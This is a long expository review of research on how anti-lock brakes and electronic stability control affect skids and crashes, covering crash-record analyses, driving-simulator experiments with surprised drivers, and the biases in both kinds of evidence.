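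The increase does not seem to have faded on slippery roads, where ABS acts most. In the 1994 study, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 29 percent on dry roads and 17 percent on wet ones. In the later data, they rose by 4 percent on dry roads and 34 percent on wet, snowy or icy ones. If drivers had been learning to use ABS, the improvement should have been greatest on slippery roads. The early wet-road figure came from a small sample, so the problem may not have grown on those roads, but the fall in the overall figure is weak evidence that education worked.

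### Steering that now works

The track experiment confirmed that people can steer violently in an emergency. The driver who steered fastest, who had ABS on the wet surface, turned the wheel at 1,335 degrees per second, more than three and a half turns per second. But on average, drivers without ABS made larger steering movements on that surface, probably because their cars did not respond. A driver with ABS feels the car begin to turn and has less reason to keep turning the wheel.

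Light trucks provide better evidence that steering matters. Many American pickups, SUVs and vans first had ABS only on the rear wheels, which helps prevent a spin but still lets the front wheels lock. Kahane and Dang found that fatal run-off-road crashes were 4 percent lower overall with this system and 7 percent lower on slippery roads, although neither figure was statistically significant. When manufacturers replaced it with four-wheel ABS, every type of fatal run-off-road crash became more common. The main difference is that four-wheel ABS lets the driver steer during hard braking, so this ability may well be part of the cause.

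### Risk-taking, drinking and soft verges

NHTSA's studies of everyday driving found no clear sign that drivers who trusted ABS went faster. By the fourth-power rule, drivers on the Ohio highways would have had to go roughly 2.5 km/h faster to cause a 9 percent increase in fatal crashes, and 8.5 km/h faster to cause a 34 percent increase. The measured difference was only 0.6 km/h. A smaller increase in speed could matter on a slippery bend, but nobody measured speeds there.

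Harless and Hoffer argued in 2002 that drinking drivers accounted for almost all of the early increase. According to Kahane and Dang, Harless and Hoffer found that drinking drivers of cars with ABS had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected from 1993 to 1995, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. They suggested that drinking drivers were especially unlikely to use ABS properly.

Kahane and Dang tested this with their own data. When they gave drinking and sober drivers separate control groups, run-off-road crashes rose by 54 percent among drinking drivers and fell by 1 percent among sober ones. But the control group for drinking drivers had only 272 crashes in the cars that mostly lacked ABS and 205 in those that mostly had it. Taken literally, that drop would mean that people drank much less when their car had ABS. Kahane and Dang thought the drop was due to chance, so they used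 the full control group for both drinking and sober drivers. Run-off-road crashes on slippery roads then rose by 26 percent among drinking drivers and 23 percent among sober ones.

This is strong evidence that drinking does not explain the lasting increase. It is weaker evidence about the early increase, because the two analyses share only the data from 1995. Kahane and Dang also point out that many drinking drivers who run off the road never brake, so ABS could not have affected their crashes.

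ABS can also lengthen a car's stopping distance on a gravel verge. The average increase in NHTSA's gravel tests was 27 percent. With that increase, a car that leaves the road at 80 km/h would still be travelling at about 37 km/h at the point where it would have stopped without ABS. That could turn a harmless departure into a fatal one. But the longer stopping distance should also matter beside dry roads, where the increase in crashes was small, and it does not explain why so many cars hit things sideways.

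### A skid that ABS cannot stop

A car that hits a tree sideways has usually started to rotate before the impact. ABS can prevent rotation that starts when the rear wheels lock, but not rotation caused by steering too much for the available grip. Kahane and Dang suggest that, on a wet road, even moderate steering during hard braking may start a skid.

A driver braking hard with ABS might need to steer only slightly to exceed the tyres' grip. Suppose a car is braking from 80 km/h on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and ABS holds each tyre at 95 percent of its grip. The friction circle then leaves only 31 percent of the grip for turning. The tightest curve the car can follow at that speed has a radius of about 270 metres, a gentle bend, compared with about 84 metres without braking. Braking also takes weight off the rear tyres, so they may slide first and let the car swing round.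 ABS does not measure the car's rotation and cannot correct it. Without ABS, the front wheels would probably have locked, and the car would have slid on without turning.

This explanation fits the crash data best. It accounts for the large increase in sideways impacts, the concentration of crashes on slippery roads, and the difference between rear-wheel and four-wheel ABS, and it does not depend on drivers misunderstanding the pedal. If it is right, the increase happens because cars respond to steering that would have had no effect with locked wheels, and carelessness and lost skill have little to do with it.

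However, none of these studies tested this explanation directly. In NHTSA's track tests, every car with four-wheel ABS completed its curves and lane changes during panic braking on wet surfaces, but expert drivers were steering. Locked wheels also cause skids, so ABS must prevent some crashes while allowing others, and the total would not obviously rise. Kahane and Dang offered the explanation only as a partial one and wrote that the cause was unknown.

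### ABS together with ESC

ESC can correct the kind of rotation that ABS cannot. Kahane and Dang estimated the effect of having both systems by combining their own figure for ABS with NHTSA's estimate that adding ESC to a car with ABS cuts fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent:

1 − (1.09 × 0.64) = 0.30

A passenger car with both ABS and ESC should therefore have about 30 percent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than one with neither. For light trucks and vans, the estimated reduction is 68 percent. The ESC figures were early ones, based on crashes up to 2004. Some of ESC's benefit in passenger cars may come from undoing harm that came with ABS, since the reduction is 36 percent compared with a car that has only ABS but 30 percent compared with one that has neither.

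Researchers may never learn from more crash data why ABS had this effect. Many of the cars that made the comparison possible were already near the end of their service lives in 2009, and newer American cars have ESC as well as ABS.

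## Experiments with drivers who lose grip without warning

In an experiment, researchers can put two similar groups of drivers into the same emergency, one with ESC and one without, and count how many lose control. Every driver faces the emergency, so the comparison isn't skewed by the milder skids that ESC keeps out of crash records. The emergency has to be a surprise, because drivers who expect it will prepare. It also must not injure anyone, so most of these experiments use simulators.

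### Setting up the surprise

Several of the largest studies used NHTSA's National Advanced Driving Simulator at the University of Iowa. The driver sits in a real car body inside a dome that can travel 20 metres forwards and sideways and turn 330 degrees, so the driver feels the car brake, swerve and rotate.

Researchers have to hide the purpose of these experiments from the drivers. In *Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios*, Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues (2003) studied how drivers react when the tread peels off a rear tyre at high speed. They told the drivers that the study was about how realistic the simulator felt. Afterwards they revealed the real purpose and asked the drivers not to discuss it for about a month, so that later participants would not hear of it.

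*Design of Simulator Scenarios to Study Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control Systems* (Watson, Papelis and Ahmad, 2006) discusses how hard it is to design events that are repeatable yet unexpected, and that bring most drivers to the point of losing control. *Evaluating vehicle stability support systems by measuring, analyzing, and modeling driver behavior* (Markkula, 2013) describes an earlier project in which hidden vehicles were supposed to appear suddenly in front of truck drivers. In preliminary tests, the drivers slowed down or moved over in advance and were never in danger. The team then had a moose run across the road, but many drivers did not steer around it. Some said they would rather hit an animal than swerve in a heavy truck.

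For the next study, Markkula's team chose a scenario in which a car overtakes the truck, moves in front of it and brakes for no apparent reason. They tried six versions on 25 drivers. When the car braked hard and close, drivers often hit it before steering, and when it left them plenty of room, they changed lanes calmly. The team used a version in between, which had made several drivers steer violently.

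Researchers can take each driver completely by surprise only once, so the experiments are expensive and even a large study may contain few real skids.

### Deciding who has lost control

Researchers need a fixed rule for when a skid counts as a loss of control. *Determining Loss of Control as a Means of Assessing ESC Effectiveness* (Papelis, 2006) presents an algorithm based on the sideslip angle, the direction the car points and the yaw rate. Markkula and colleagues applied it to trucks. They counted a run as a loss of control if the sideslip angle ever exceeded 45 degrees, or if, when the simulator's safety system stopped the run, the truck was pointing more than 45 degrees away from the road or rotating faster than 20 degrees per second. They also counted any run in which the truck would have left the road beyond the shoulder.

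In the tyre study, Ranney and colleagues used a much lower threshold, counting a yaw rate above 15 degrees per second, even for a moment, as a loss of control. If a vehicle rotates at 17 degrees per second, reaches a sideslip angle of 30 degrees and then straightens out, its driver has lost control by this rule but not by the rule in the truck study. The percentages of drivers who lost control can therefore be compared between groups in the same experiment, but not between different experiments.

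To check the lower threshold, Ranney and colleagues compared the yaw rates with video of all 216 runs, which also provided rare evidence of how often drivers recover. Drivers lost control completely in 81 runs, and passed the threshold and then regained control in only two. None of these vehicles had ABS or ESC. The result hardly supports the idea that drivers who had to manage without ESC were good at correcting skids, although a damaged tyre at motorway speed is a harsh test.

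### Cars with ESC on and off

The best-known comparison is *An empirical study of the effectiveness of electronic stability control system* (2010), by Papelis, Watson and Brown. They tested 120 people in the Iowa simulator, half with ESC on and half with it off. Five percent lost control with ESC and 30 percent without it.

NHTSA describes the three emergencies in its 2006 proposal for the American ESC rule. In one, a vehicle backed out of a driveway into the driver's lane on a road with a 65 mph (105 km/h) limit, while another came towards the driver in the left lane. The driver had to swerve out and back at high speed. In another, the driver took a bend without trouble at the speed limit, then entered one that looked similar but tightened out of sight. In the third, a short gust of wind pushed the car towards oncoming traffic.

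Half of the drivers were men and half were women, in three age groups between 18 and 65. NHTSA reports that ESC helped all of these groups about equally. It also gives slightly different totals, with drivers losing control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC (28 percent) and 6 of 179 with it (3 percent). ESC prevented between 83 and 88 percent of the losses of control, depending on the figures used.

These numbers imply that each driver faced all three emergencies, since 60 drivers would make 180 runs, and NHTSA mentions that one run in each group had to stop early. Only the first emergency could have been a complete surprise, because a driver who has just swerved around a reversing car is likely to approach the next bend more warily.

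The study's designers also chose how severe the emergencies were. A tighter bend or a stronger gust would have changed both percentages, so the 30 percent is not an estimate of how often people lose control in ordinary emergencies. On a slippery enough road, ESC could not have kept the car on course, but the study is strong evidence that it helps surprised drivers on roads where the tyres still have grip.

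Bosch and Continental Teves, which both make ESC, had formed a coalition to promote it, and the coalition paid for the study and planned to publicise the results, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. The study simulated two vehicles, an Oldsmobile Intrigue with Bosch's system and a Ford Expedition with Continental's. The sponsors had an interest in testing emergencies that ESC handles well, and none of the three tested took place on ice or deep water. But the difference was very large, and studies with other sponsors also found a benefit from ESC.

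Mazzae and colleagues carried out a wet-road study for the US government in 2005. Markkula and colleagues reviewed the American simulator studies and report that electronic stability control (ESC) consistently and significantly reduced the risk of a crash. The largest of these experiments had about 200 drivers.

A Swedish experiment studied skids caused by a side collision rather than by the driver's steering. When another vehicle hits a car from the side, the sudden sideways acceleration can resemble a sensor fault, and the ESC computer may then switch the system off. *Implementation, validation and evaluation of an ESC system during a side impact* (Andersson, 2009) investigated whether it would be better to keep ESC working. In a moving simulator, drivers who were not expecting a collision felt a blow from the side that pushed the car into a skid. Five drivers lost control without ESC,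 and none did with it.

Andersson warns that the result is statistically uncertain because the drivers did not all have the same speed at impact. The drivers were friends and other volunteers, the ESC was a basic version written for the simulator, and ABS was switched off. In a further part of the experiment, drivers knew about the impact in advance but still lost control in 45 percent of runs without ESC, compared with 2 percent with it. Andersson estimated that ESC shortened the time needed to stabilise the car by 40 to 62 percent.

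The side impact matters because the car is already rotating when ESC first has to act. Andersson's results suggest that ESC can still save a car that has been knocked off course, at least if its tyres have grip left. Ilie and colleagues argued that ESC is poorly suited to recovery, which may well be true of a car that is sliding on all four tyres.

### Looking for conflict between driver and system

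In their truck study, Markkula and colleagues tested whether ESC hinders drivers who know how to handle a skid, which none of these car studies was designed to do. ESC infers the driver's intention from the steering angle, and experienced drivers might steer in ways that make this inference wrong. If so, ESC should help them less than it helps novices, or make them work harder at the steering wheel.

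Twenty of the 48 drivers were novices, mostly from a local driving school, and 28 were experienced drivers from haulage companies. The simulated truck ran the same ESC software as Volvo's production trucks, and drivers could hear air escaping from the brakes when the system acted. Nobody mentioned ESC or emergencies to the drivers beforehand. They were on a winter motorway with a limit of 80 km/h when the overtaking car pulled in ahead and braked at 0.35 g. At the same time, the friction coefficient dropped from 0.7 to 0.25, although the road looked the same. The truck could then slow at no more than about 0.25 g, so the driver had to steer as well as brake to avoid a collision.

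Twenty-five drivers hit the car, including 11 who never steered. Everyone who began to steer with less than about two seconds left before the collision hit the car, however far they turned the wheel. Only nine of the 48 drivers manoeuvred hard enough that ESC triggered, or would have if it had been on. Three of these nine lost control, all after turning the steering wheel about 100 degrees or more.

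Two of the three drivers who lost control had ESC on. This is not evidence against ESC, because about half of all the drivers had it. Even if it made no difference, at least two of three losses of control would fall in that group about half the time. The researchers also found no statistically significant benefit from ESC in the surprise event.

They did find a possible sign of conflict in the steering. After the truck reached the car, they counted how often each driver turned the steering wheel one way and then back by at least 20 degrees. Novices made fewer of these reversals per second with ESC on than with it off, while experienced drivers made more. This could mean that ESC made the job easier for novices and harder for experienced drivers.

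The result is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers included all 48 drivers in this calculation. ESC would have needed to correct the truck's rotation for at most nine of them, and it could hardly have affected the steering of the other 39. The difference is therefore due to either a few drivers or chance. The researchers also ran many statistical tests, and they acknowledge that some would be expected to come out significant by chance.

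### The same drivers when they expected the skid

To collect more skids, Markkula and colleagues had 24 of the drivers repeat the emergency 12 times each, six times with ESC and six without. The researchers told the drivers that the road was slippery and whether ESC was on. Cars kept overtaking, and some then braked. Most of these soon sped up again, so the driver could avoid a collision by braking alone, but with the others the driver had to steer. The drivers did not know which kind was coming, so they waited before steering, much as they had in the surprise event.

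This produced 287 usable runs, and in 217 of them the driver manoeuvred hard enough to trigger ESC. Drivers now skidded less and lost control less often with ESC on, and the reduction in lost control was significant for novices and experienced drivers separately. The test statistics also imply that none of the 24 drivers lost control more often with ESC than without it.

The pattern in the steering reversals did not recur, although ESC had far more opportunity to cause it. Experienced drivers may still have gained a little less than novices. The experienced drivers' average skid was smaller with ESC on, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markkula adds that 7 of the 24 drivers skidded slightly more on average with ESC than without it. Each driver made only six runs with ESC and six without, so that could easily be chance, for example because a driver happened to start steering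 later in the runs with ESC.

Markkula and colleagues considered two possible explanations for the conflict in the surprise event, if it was real. Experienced drivers may have a refined technique that ESC misinterprets and obstructs, or they may mistakenly countersteer too much and for too long, which ESC also misinterprets. They later found that truck drivers keep turning the wheel against the rotation until it stops, which fits the second explanation better.

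The conflict was more likely a chance result, because it appeared in an event with nine relevant manoeuvres but not in one with 217. A serious objection is that drivers in the repeated runs knew that a skid was coming and whether ESC was on, so experienced drivers could have adjusted their steering to suit it. If they did, the data would not show a conflict that exists only when people are surprised.

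Markkula tested this objection by comparing how the same people steered in the two situations. He had usable data from both for eight drivers. They turned the wheel about as far and as fast when they expected the emergency as when it surprised them, and the two who steered most aggressively the first time did so again. He also fitted a mathematical model to each driver's steering in the repeated runs and used it to predict that driver's steering in the surprise event. For the four drivers who had skidded by more than 3 degrees, the model explained 63 percent of the variation in how fast they turned the wheel, nearly as much as the 69 percent it explained in repeated runs that he had not used to fit it.

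The comparison suggests that people steer in much the same way whether or not they expect a skid, though it included only four drivers. The one exception was during the first swerve around the car, when most of them made fewer small steering reversals in the repeated runs than when they were surprised. The original sign of conflict was also in steering reversals, although later in the manoeuvre, so the repeated runs cannot completely rule out conflict.

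The best evidence on conflict between drivers and ESC still comes from Markkula's 2015 computer replays, in which ESC reduced nearly all severe skids but made a few moderate ones worse. In the simulator study, no driver fared worse overall with ESC when they risked losing control. Neither study is about cars, and nobody seems to have looked for such conflict among experienced car drivers.

### What a warning changes

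The tyre study shows how much drivers' behaviour can change when they expect a tyre failure. Ranney and colleagues had 108 people drive a simulated SUV at about 120 km/h on a straight motorway. A rear tyre lost its tread without warning, with a loud noise and strong vibration, and then had much less grip. The researchers explained what had happened, told the drivers to expect another tyre failure, and ran the test again.

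| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Steered first | 66% | 26% |
| Braked first | 0% | 58% |
| Did nothing until told of the failure | 34% | 16% |
| Lost control | 55% | 20% |

Steering first was dangerous because the damaged tyre could no longer hold the rear of the vehicle in line. At 97 km/h, turning the steering wheel 15 degrees and holding it there was enough to spin the least stable of the SUV's three versions. Sixty-six percent of the surprised drivers who steered first lost control, while 94 percent of the forewarned drivers who braked first stopped safely.

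Most of the improvement came from this switch from steering to braking. If the forewarned drivers had chosen their first response in the same proportions as when they were surprised, but had succeeded with each response as often as they did with a warning, about 42 percent would have lost control. Better handling therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the improvement, and the switch to braking for about 21. This division is rough, because the people who chose to brake may have been the better drivers.

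Before the second failure, half of the drivers also received advice to keep going straight, brake gradually and then pull off the road. They did no better than those who only knew that a tyre would fail. Knowing about the danger in advance seems to have been enough to make most people slow down first. The oldest drivers, aged 55 to 65, benefited most from the warning. Their rate of lost control fell from 69 to 17 percent.

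The drivers always took the warned test second, after they had experienced the first failure, so the effect of the warning cannot be separated from the effect of practice. The study still shows that tests of prepared drivers can badly underestimate the danger of a skid, as Ranney and colleagues point out about test tracks.

Forewarned drivers in the tyre study escaped the skid by braking early, which affects how far one can trust the runs in the ESC studies where drivers expected to skid. The truck experiment prevented this by forcing drivers to steer, so its repeated runs are a better substitute for surprise than an ordinary track test. Even so, drivers braked earlier and harder in those runs than when they were surprised, and the size of the benefit might be different on a real road.

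### What a single drive cannot measure

A more basic limit is that none of the ESC experiments measured how years of driving with the system affect a driver. The researchers switched ESC on or off for one session, so they measured only how much it directly helps a driver in a skid.

When the Iowa study took place, ESC was rare in the United States. WardsAuto gives a figure of 10 percent of new vehicles in 2003, and the share of all cars on the road must have been much smaller. Nearly all of the 120 drivers must therefore have been used to cars without it, including the half who had ESC on in the simulator. The truck drivers were in a similar position, since ESC was not yet compulsory on new trucks. The comparison that would reveal dependence has a second row that nobody has filled in:

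| Drivers who lost control | ESC off in the test | ESC on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Used to cars without ESC | 30% | 5% |
| Used to cars with ESC | Unknown | Unknown |

If drivers lose skill by relying on ESC, the missing figure on the left should be above 30 percent. If they take more risks, both missing figures could be higher. Drivers with ESC would be as likely to lose control in these emergencies as drivers who had never had it only if dependence raised the figure on the right from 5 to 30 percent. A much smaller effect could still matter to a driver whose ESC has failed.

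The experiments also gave drivers little chance to take risks. The truck drivers were told to drive at 80 km/h, and in the surprise event they did not know whether ESC was on, so someone who would normally take a snowy bend faster because of ESC could not do so.

The truck study provides limited evidence about what happens when drivers lose ESC. Half of the 24 drivers did their first six repeated runs with ESC on and then continued without it. Loss of control peaked in their first run without ESC, as it did for the drivers who began without it, so the change probably did not cause a special problem. Six runs with ESC seem not to have prepared drivers for driving without it, which is closer to a failure to learn than to a loss of skill. This result comes from a single session with a dozen drivers in each group.

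Newer research has not filled this gap. Montini, Sabbioni and Melzi (2026) used a moving simulator to study how drivers interact with a controller designed to help during aquaplaning, when conventional ESC can do little. Their experiment also studied the direct help that a system gives. When Markkula reviewed the methods in 2013, he knew of no field trial of ESC, in which researchers record ordinary drivers on real roads for months.

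A proper test would have to give some people cars with ESC and others cars without it for several years. Taking ESC away from drivers would be unethical, but researchers could run the test in a country where carmakers still sell the same model with and without it. They could recruit people about to buy the version without ESC and give a randomly chosen half of them the version with it, so nobody would end up with a less safe car than they had planned to buy.

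After three winters, every driver would come to a simulator under a cover story and experience one unexpected skid. ESC would work for some drivers in each group and be switched off without the others' knowledge, to fill all four cells of the table. Drivers should choose their own speed, so that the researchers can measure any extra risk-taking before the skid begins. Some should hit a patch so slippery that ESC cannot keep the car on its path, since drivers with ESC still face such skids. The researchers would record the first movement of the steering wheel and pedals and the outcome, because a driver who freezes has a different problem from one who countersteers too long.

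Such a study would need about 1,200 drivers, six times as many as the largest of the American simulator experiments, and more if the slippery patch is a separate test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent among drivers with ESC off, researchers would need about 160 people in each of the two groups. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent with ESC on, they would need about 435 in each. Every driver would have to keep the same car for three years and could then be tested by surprise only once.

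## What crash records show about stability control

Crash records cover ordinary drivers who choose their own speed and may have had ESC for years, which the simulator experiments could not do. But researchers cannot assign drivers to cars, so they have to compare cars that differ as little as possible apart from ESC.

### How the comparison works

*Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (Sivinski, 2011) updated the US government's earlier evaluation of ESC. It used only models that went from no ESC to standard ESC, because a car's identification number generally does not show whether the buyer chose optional ESC. Where possible, it compared the last two model years before the change with the first two after it.

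The newer cars had spent less time on the road when the data ended, so they had fewer crashes of every kind. Sivinski allowed for this by using much the same control group of crashes as Kahane and Dang did for ABS.

One model in the study had 19 fatal rollovers and 87 control crashes before it got ESC, and 5 rollovers and 38 control crashes afterwards:

(5 / 38) / (19 / 87) = 0.1316 / 0.2184 = 0.60

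Rollovers fell by 74 percent, but control crashes also fell by 56 percent, so ESC is estimated to have reduced rollovers by only 40 percent. A single car model has too few crashes for a reliable estimate. For this one, a standard formula gives 95 percent confidence bounds from a 79 percent reduction to a 73 percent increase, which is why researchers combine data from dozens of models.

Sivinski also tested the method on vehicles that all lacked ESC, by moving the comparison back two years. The ratio should then have been close to 1, but for several light trucks it was significantly lower. Something other than ESC, perhaps a series of small improvements in stability, was already making these trucks less likely to have the kinds of crash that ESC prevents. The estimates for light trucks may therefore be too high, and Sivinski could not work out by how much.

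### The American estimates

Electronic stability control (ESC) reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 50 percent in cars and 55 percent in light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans), according to the crash counts in Sivinski's study. Sivinski's summary swaps the two percentages, and NHTSA has repeated the swapped figures. Cars without ESC had 253 fatal single-vehicle crashes and 177 control crashes, while cars with ESC had 125 and 174, a 50 percent reduction relative to control crashes.

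Even 50 percent is probably too high for cars. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) repeated the analysis with crashes up to 2011 and found a 38 percent reduction. It had 2,443 control crashes for cars, compared with 351 in Sivinski's study, and included more of the cheaper models that got ESC later. Kahane called one of Sivinski's 2011 results for cars, a 47 percent reduction in fatal collisions with fixed objects, implausibly high.

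Kahane also kept the mix of models similar in the two groups. In Sivinski's data, fatal crashes fell by 23 percent in cars and 20 percent in light trucks, but by only 18 percent in the two combined, because the mix had changed so much.

| Fatal crashes | Reduction in cars (95% bounds) | Reduction in light trucks (95% bounds) |
|---|---|---|
| All single-vehicle crashes, except with pedestrians and cyclists | 38% (30 to 45%) | 56% (50 to 61%) |
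| Rollovers that were not the result of an earlier impact | 60% (49 to 68%) | 74% (68 to 79%) |
| Other single-vehicle crashes | 31% (22 to 39%) | 45% (39 to 51%) |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | 16% (4 to 26%) | 16% (8 to 24%) |

NHTSA has since adopted Kahane's estimates. They are the best American figures for fatal crashes, but Kahane did not repeat the test on cars without ESC, so they could still have the same upward bias.

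Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals may be an exception to the benefit of ESC. Sivinski found 9 percent more fatal collisions of this kind with ESC, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sivinski suggested that the increase might still be real, because ESC can weaken the effect of a driver's steering or braking and so might make it harder to swerve around someone. Kahane, using more data and excluding animals, found an increase of about 5 percent, which was also not statistically significant. If ESC does prevent a useful emergency manoeuvre, the effect is too small to detect in 18 years of American fatal crashes.

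*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), the newest official American evaluation, includes nonfatal crashes. It used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 to compare 122 models before and after they got ESC. Vehicles with ESC had a 48 percent lower risk of a single-vehicle rollover, with bounds of 16 and 67 percent. The range is wide because rollovers are rare. Webb also had to leave out about half of the vehicles because their speeds were not recorded.

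Large reductions in one type of crash can make ESC's overall effect seem larger than it is. Sivinski found that ESC halved police-reported single-vehicle crashes but reduced all police-reported crashes by only 6 percent. Most crashes happen without a skid, for example when a driver runs into the car ahead in slow traffic.

### Results from other countries and Nordic winters

Research outside the United States also points to a large benefit, but the estimates vary widely. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes* (Høye, 2011) combined 12 studies and estimated that ESC prevents about 40 percent of crashes involving loss of control. Rollovers fell by 50 percent, run-off-road crashes by 40 percent and single-vehicle crashes by 25 percent. Høye warned that these figures are probably somewhat too high, especially for non-fatal crashes.

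Publication bias is one possible reason. If small studies that find little benefit often go unpublished, the average published benefit will be too high. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn tested for this in their combined analysis of 23 studies by checking whether smaller studies reported larger effects. They found signs of it for run-off-road crashes and for injury crashes as a whole, but not for rollovers or fatal single-vehicle crashes.

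Their analysis also shows how much the estimates depend on method. Two Swedish studies of fatal loss-of-control crashes, covering nearly the same years, found reductions of 74 and 23 percent. Some researchers count only crashes they think ESC could have prevented. In a Canadian study, ESC reduced such crashes by 41 percent, but they were only 24 percent of all crashes, so the overall reduction was about 10 percent.

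Drivers in the Nordic countries face months of snow and ice, which makes the region a harder test of ESC. Swedish researchers estimated that ESC reduced serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes by 49 percent on ice or snow and 56 percent on wet roads. The margins of error were about 30 and 24 percentage points, too wide to tell on which surface ESC helps more. *The effectiveness of electronic stability control in reducing real-world crashes*, a review of early research, reports that several studies found a greater benefit on slippery roads than on dry ones.

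ESC probably helps on slippery roads because many winter skids begin at one end of the car, when the driver lifts off the accelerator or turns a little too sharply. ESC can then act while the tyres at the other end still grip. It can do little once all four tyres are sliding.

*Crash risk of ESC-fitted passenger cars* (Koisaari, Kari and colleagues, 2019) compared crashes in Finland per kilometre travelled, so it did not need a control group of crashes. From 2009 to 2013, cars with ESC covered 89.3 billion kilometres and those without it 72.4 billion. Per kilometre, drivers with ESC caused 64 percent fewer run-off-road crashes with injuries and, excluding suicides and sudden illness, 82 percent fewer fatal ones.

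Such large differences cannot be due to ESC alone. The cars with ESC were mostly newer and protected their occupants better, so the same crash was less likely to injure or kill anyone. They were also driven about 26,600 kilometres a year, more than twice as far as the cars without ESC. Cars driven that far probably do a larger share of their driving on motorways, where the risk per kilometre is lower. Koisaari and colleagues adjusted for the owner's age and gender and the car's weight, but not for the type of road.

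### Careful buyers

The first people to buy cars with ESC may have been careful drivers who would have skidded less in any car. Suppose ESC prevents 30 percent of skidding crashes, and its buyers would have had 20 percent fewer of these crashes even without it. If other drivers hit them as often as they hit anyone else, the ratio of skidding crashes to control crashes falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, of the ratio for cars without ESC. The study's estimate of ESC's effect would then be a 44 percent reduction instead of 30 percent.

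*Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* (2015), a Danish study, adjusted for several differences between drivers and found that age, gender, driving experience and seat belt use were all significant. Without such adjustments, a study could easily attribute the effects of careful driving to stability control.

The American method reduces this problem, because buyers of a model with standard ESC could not choose to go without it. A few may have waited for the new model year to get ESC, but most probably bought the car for other reasons.

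Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's results also fit poorly with a large bias from careful buyers. Studies that compared the same models before and after ESC was added found reductions about 14 percentage points larger than studies that compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it. If careful buyers explained much of the benefit, the comparisons of all cars should have found the larger reductions, because the drivers of different models can differ more.

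The estimated benefit should also have shrunk as ESC spread to people who had not sought it out. In the combined analysis it fell by less than half a percentage point per year, which af Wåhlberg and Dorn consider very weak support for the idea. NHTSA's estimates of the benefit in fatal single-vehicle car crashes show no steady decline either: 36 percent in 2007, 50 percent in 2011 and 38 percent in 2014.

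ESC might help less when a car passes to a second or third owner who drives less carefully. Webb's results are some evidence against this, because many of the cars were several years old by 2013 and must have changed owners. But the margin of error is so wide that a moderate decline in ESC's benefit could go unnoticed.

The strongest challenge to all these estimates comes from national trends. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) compared American fatal crashes from 1991 to 2021 with the decline that earlier estimates predicted as ESC spread. They found no effect on single-vehicle crashes, and an effect on rollovers that was at most two-thirds of previous estimates. Crash rates were already falling before ESC arrived and fell more slowly afterwards.

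A trend study includes every driver, so it can't be distorted by careful drivers being more likely to buy cars with ESC. But even a large benefit would be hard to detect this way. If cars with ESC accounted for 60 percent of driving by the end of a 15-year period, a 38 percent reduction would lower the national total by about 23 percent, or 1.7 percent a year. Other influences on national trends could easily hide that. The last two years also fell during the pandemic, when American road deaths rose sharply. The result is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model with and without ESC.

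### Extra risk, and harm that an average can hide

Crash records already include the consequences of any extra risk that drivers took. If people with ESC went faster on wet bends and some ran off the road, those crashes reduce the measured benefit of ESC. Kahane's 38 percent could mean that nobody drove differently, or that ESC would have prevented 50 percent of these crashes but riskier driving offset about a quarter of that benefit. Either way, adaptation did not cancel the benefit in those years, and Høye also judged that it was unlikely to do so.

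Af Wåhlberg and Dorn object that careless drivers could add to the control crashes and so make ESC look better, but this objection is weaker against the American studies. A driver who follows too closely and hits the car ahead is usually at fault, so these studies count the crash as an at-fault collision, not a control crash. Kahane found 16 percent fewer fatal at-fault collisions with ESC, and Sivinski found almost no change in at-fault collisions among all police-reported crashes. Police can misjudge fault, but a large increase in careless driving should have shown up in these figures.

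Webb's estimate is less useful for this purpose because it compares vehicles travelling at the same speed, which would exclude most of the harm if ESC had encouraged people to drive faster. But the speeding would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit. In Webb's data, each extra mile per hour raised the odds that a crash was a rollover by 4.7 percent, so a vehicle with ESC would have to go about 14 mph (23 km/h) faster than one without it to have the same odds.

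The risk of a fatal crash can fall on average while rising for a minority of drivers. Suppose one driver in 20 trusts ESC so much that their risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash rises by 57 percent, while everyone else's falls by 43 percent. If all of them started with the same risk, the overall reduction would still be 38 percent. Such a minority might include drivers who say in surveys that they would go faster through deep puddles, but the crash studies do not record what drivers believed about their cars.

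A gradual loss of driver skill would be even harder to detect, because it could make ESC look more effective. If a group of cars without ESC had 100 skidding crashes and an equal number of cars with ESC had 62, the estimated benefit would be 38 percent. If all drivers then became worse at correcting a skid, crashes in the group without ESC might rise to 120 while ESC kept the other group at 62. The estimated benefit would rise to 48 percent, although nobody was safer.

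When someone used to ESC borrows an older car and spins it on a wet roundabout, the record lists a crash in a car without ESC. This adds to the apparent benefit of the system, even if dependence on it contributed to the crash. To find such cases, researchers would need to know what each driver had driven before. A country with good vehicle registers, such as Finland, might be able to link owners to their previous cars. Researchers could then compare people who moved from a car with ESC to one without it with people who had never owned a car with ESC.

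### Crashes that still happen with ESC

If ESC prevents 38 percent of fatal single-vehicle crashes in cars, the other 62 percent still happen. Kahane's data included 98 fatal rollovers and 611 other fatal single-vehicle crashes in cars with ESC. The American evaluations do not sort these crashes by cause, so they cannot show how many began with a skid that ESC failed to control.

Some of these crashes involve no skid. A driver who falls asleep and drifts into a tree may never reach the limit of the tyres' grip. In a summary of Koisaari's doctoral research, Aalto University (2019) notes that safety systems cannot prevent deliberate crashes or active but mistaken steering or pedal use. ESC helps the car follow the steering, so it can also help a driver follow a badly chosen path.

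ESC cannot prevent every skid, most clearly when a car enters a bend too fast. Speed also makes leaving the road more dangerous. In Webb's model, a vehicle going 10 mph faster had 58 percent higher odds of rolling over, whether or not it had ESC.

If the Swedish estimate is right, ESC prevents only about half of serious loss-of-control crashes on ice and snow. In some of the others, ESC probably corrects the first slide, but the driver then reaches a bend or junction where the car has too little grip to turn or stop.

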